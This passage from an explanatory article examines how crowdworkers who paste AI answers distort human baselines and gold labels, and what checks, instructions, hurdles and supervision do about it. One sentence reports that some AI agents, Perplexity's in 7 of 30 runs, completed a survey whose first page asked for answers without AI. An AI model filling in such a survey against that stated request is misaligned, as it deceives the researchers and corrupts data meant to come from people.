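The average is 76%. Since chance agreement is 50%, kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.52. The next table adds a weaker model that is right 60% of the time.

| | Nobody pastes | 40% paste from the better model | 40% paste from the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 80% | 84% | 72% |
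| Observed agreement | 68% | 76% | 67% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

With the weaker model, the human baseline falls by 8 points but kappa barely changes, so a team that monitored only kappa would miss the drop. The pasted answers are worse, which lowers agreement, but they are also identical, which raises it, and the two effects nearly cancel. This is another case of shared errors, here caused by workers using the same software.

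The damage can be greater if the workers also supply the gold labels. Suppose five people vote on each image, and two of them paste from the better model. The vote is right 94% of the time, the same as when nobody pastes. But the model's answer now gets two of the five votes on every image, so it wins unless all three other workers disagree with it. The model scores 94% against these gold labels, although its true accuracy is 90%. A rival model that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes scores about 86%, which is 8 or 9 points lower.

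*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes two effects of openly AI-assisted labelling, where researchers show annotators a model's suggestions. Annotators who see the same suggestions agree with each other more, and the model looks better than it is when it is scored against their labels.

A team could correct the human baseline if it knew what share of workers had pasted answers from a model and how accurate that model was. In the example, (84% − 0.4 × 90%) / 0.6 gives the true 80%. But if the team knew only that the share was between 20% and 61%, as in the study from June 2023, the true human score could be between about 75% and 82.5%.

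Real workers may not use AI as consistently as this example assumes. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question to check whether participants had understood a paragraph. The chatbots they tried answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of other participants. Perhaps the suspected users pasted in AI text for the written questions and answered the rest at random, which would pull a human baseline down towards guessing instead of towards the model's score. However, the comparison is also partly between platforms, since 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on Mechanical Turk and nearly all of the other participants were on Prolific.

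### Finding workers who copy a model's labels

A common quality check is to drop workers who often disagree with the rest. It works badly when several workers copy answers from the same AI model, because their answers agree with each other. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check that removes the advantage workers get from this kind of agreement.

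The researcher has a language model label the same items, then groups the items by the model's label. Within a group, such as all comments that the model labels toxic, the researcher measures how often two workers agree on the same comment, then subtracts how often one worker's label for a comment matches the other's label for a different comment in the group. Workers who copied the model gave every comment in the group the same label, so the two rates are equal and the score is zero. Workers who read the comments score higher because they notice differences between comments to which the model gave the same label.

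Zhang and colleagues tested this on three sets of labels for offensive comments and one set of preferences between chatbot answers. They replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed or mostly gave the most common label. They measured the chance that a real worker would score higher than a cheater, where 0.5 means the check does no better than chance. The result was 0.60 to 0.80 with plain agreement and 0.85 to 0.94 with the new check.

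The check works best if the researcher uses the same model as the cheaters. It also depends on people noticing things the model misses, so it will weaken as models improve. Nobody in the experiment was trying to cheat. All the tasks used text, but the method needs only labels and should work on images too.

### Instructions and technical hurdles

The best evidence on preventing workers from using AI comes from a second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, run on Prolific in July 2023. They randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the summary task. Some versions asked workers not to use AI, and some made using it harder by showing the text as an image or disabling copy and paste.

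| Version | AI use, estimated by a detector | Workers who admitted AI use |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Text shown as an image | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| Copy and paste disabled | 24.1% | 4.9% |
| Direct request and image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Direct request, copy and paste disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% |

Asking workers not to use AI and also making it harder to use cut estimated use by a little over 40%. The request alone cut it by less than 4 percentage points, but the share of workers who admitted using AI fell by four-fifths. These figures are rough, with about 80 people per version of the task, but they suggest that asking people not to use AI partly leads them to hide it. Showing text as an image is also a weaker obstacle now that ordinary chatbots can read images.

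These measures can make the answers worse. Among summaries that the detector classified as human, those by workers who had received the direct request kept fewer of the important keywords. Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste for 51 workers on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. This estimate isn't comparable with the earlier 83.7%, because pasting had been their main evidence of AI use. Useless responses, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, became a new problem and made up 29.4% of the total. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) disabled copying and right-clicking on the same platform and still rejected 49.2% of the submissions.

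Asking for answers without AI takes almost no effort, however, and some AI agents comply. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested agents on a survey whose first page made this request. The Claude agent refused the survey in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent completed it in 7 of 30.

Hurdles also exclude people. A blind person's screen reader can't read text in an image unless the team supplies a description, and someone with limited English may want to paste a question into a translator. Six of the researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey considered AI acceptable as help for non-native speakers. For a test of what people can see in a picture, allowing translation may be better than excluding everyone who needs it.

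Higher pay might also reduce AI use, or it might attract more people who intend to automate the work. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered trial with about 4,000 planned participants, varies base pay and tracks signs of AI use.

### Identity checks and supervision

Identity checks can stop one person from running many accounts, but a verified worker can still ask a chatbot. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company's safeguards include "bank-grade" identity verification and software that looks for bots. Prolific's low rates of suspected AI use are consistent with these measures working, but the platforms differ in so many ways that the effect of the identity check alone is unknown.

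The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries with little English. Stricter identity checks would catch some of them, but would also turn away honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to give them to a company.

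*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI on biology tasks, monitored the experts in its human baseline for AI use. The researchers hired them through the freelance platform Upwork at $200 per task, told them not to use AI, checked screenshots of their work, and compared their submissions with models' answers. The comparison can expose copied code or prose, but it helps little with multiple-choice questions, where a correct answer looks the same whether the expert worked it out or copied it.

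Supervised in-person sessions, like those ARC Prize held in San Francisco, offer the most control. Chen and colleagues found a failure rate of 2.4% in person, compared with 6% to 41% online. This is consistent with in-person sessions offering more control, but the two settings had different participants, who were not randomly assigned to them.

In-person testing excludes the most people. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the platform's work was marketed to carers, single parents and people with disabilities. She began doing it herself after an illness meant she had to work from home. Few people in these situations come to a testing centre, and nobody who lives far away does. The resulting score is more certain to come from humans, but it describes a narrower group.

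Supervision over a video call is a compromise that lets people take part from home. A benchmark team could recruit everyone from one platform and randomly assign half of them to supervised calls. In the worked example with the better model, the unsupervised group would average 84% and the supervised group 80%. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points between people, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so the team would probably detect the 4-point gap. The team should also report how many people declined the call, because those who had planned to use AI are the most likely to drop out.
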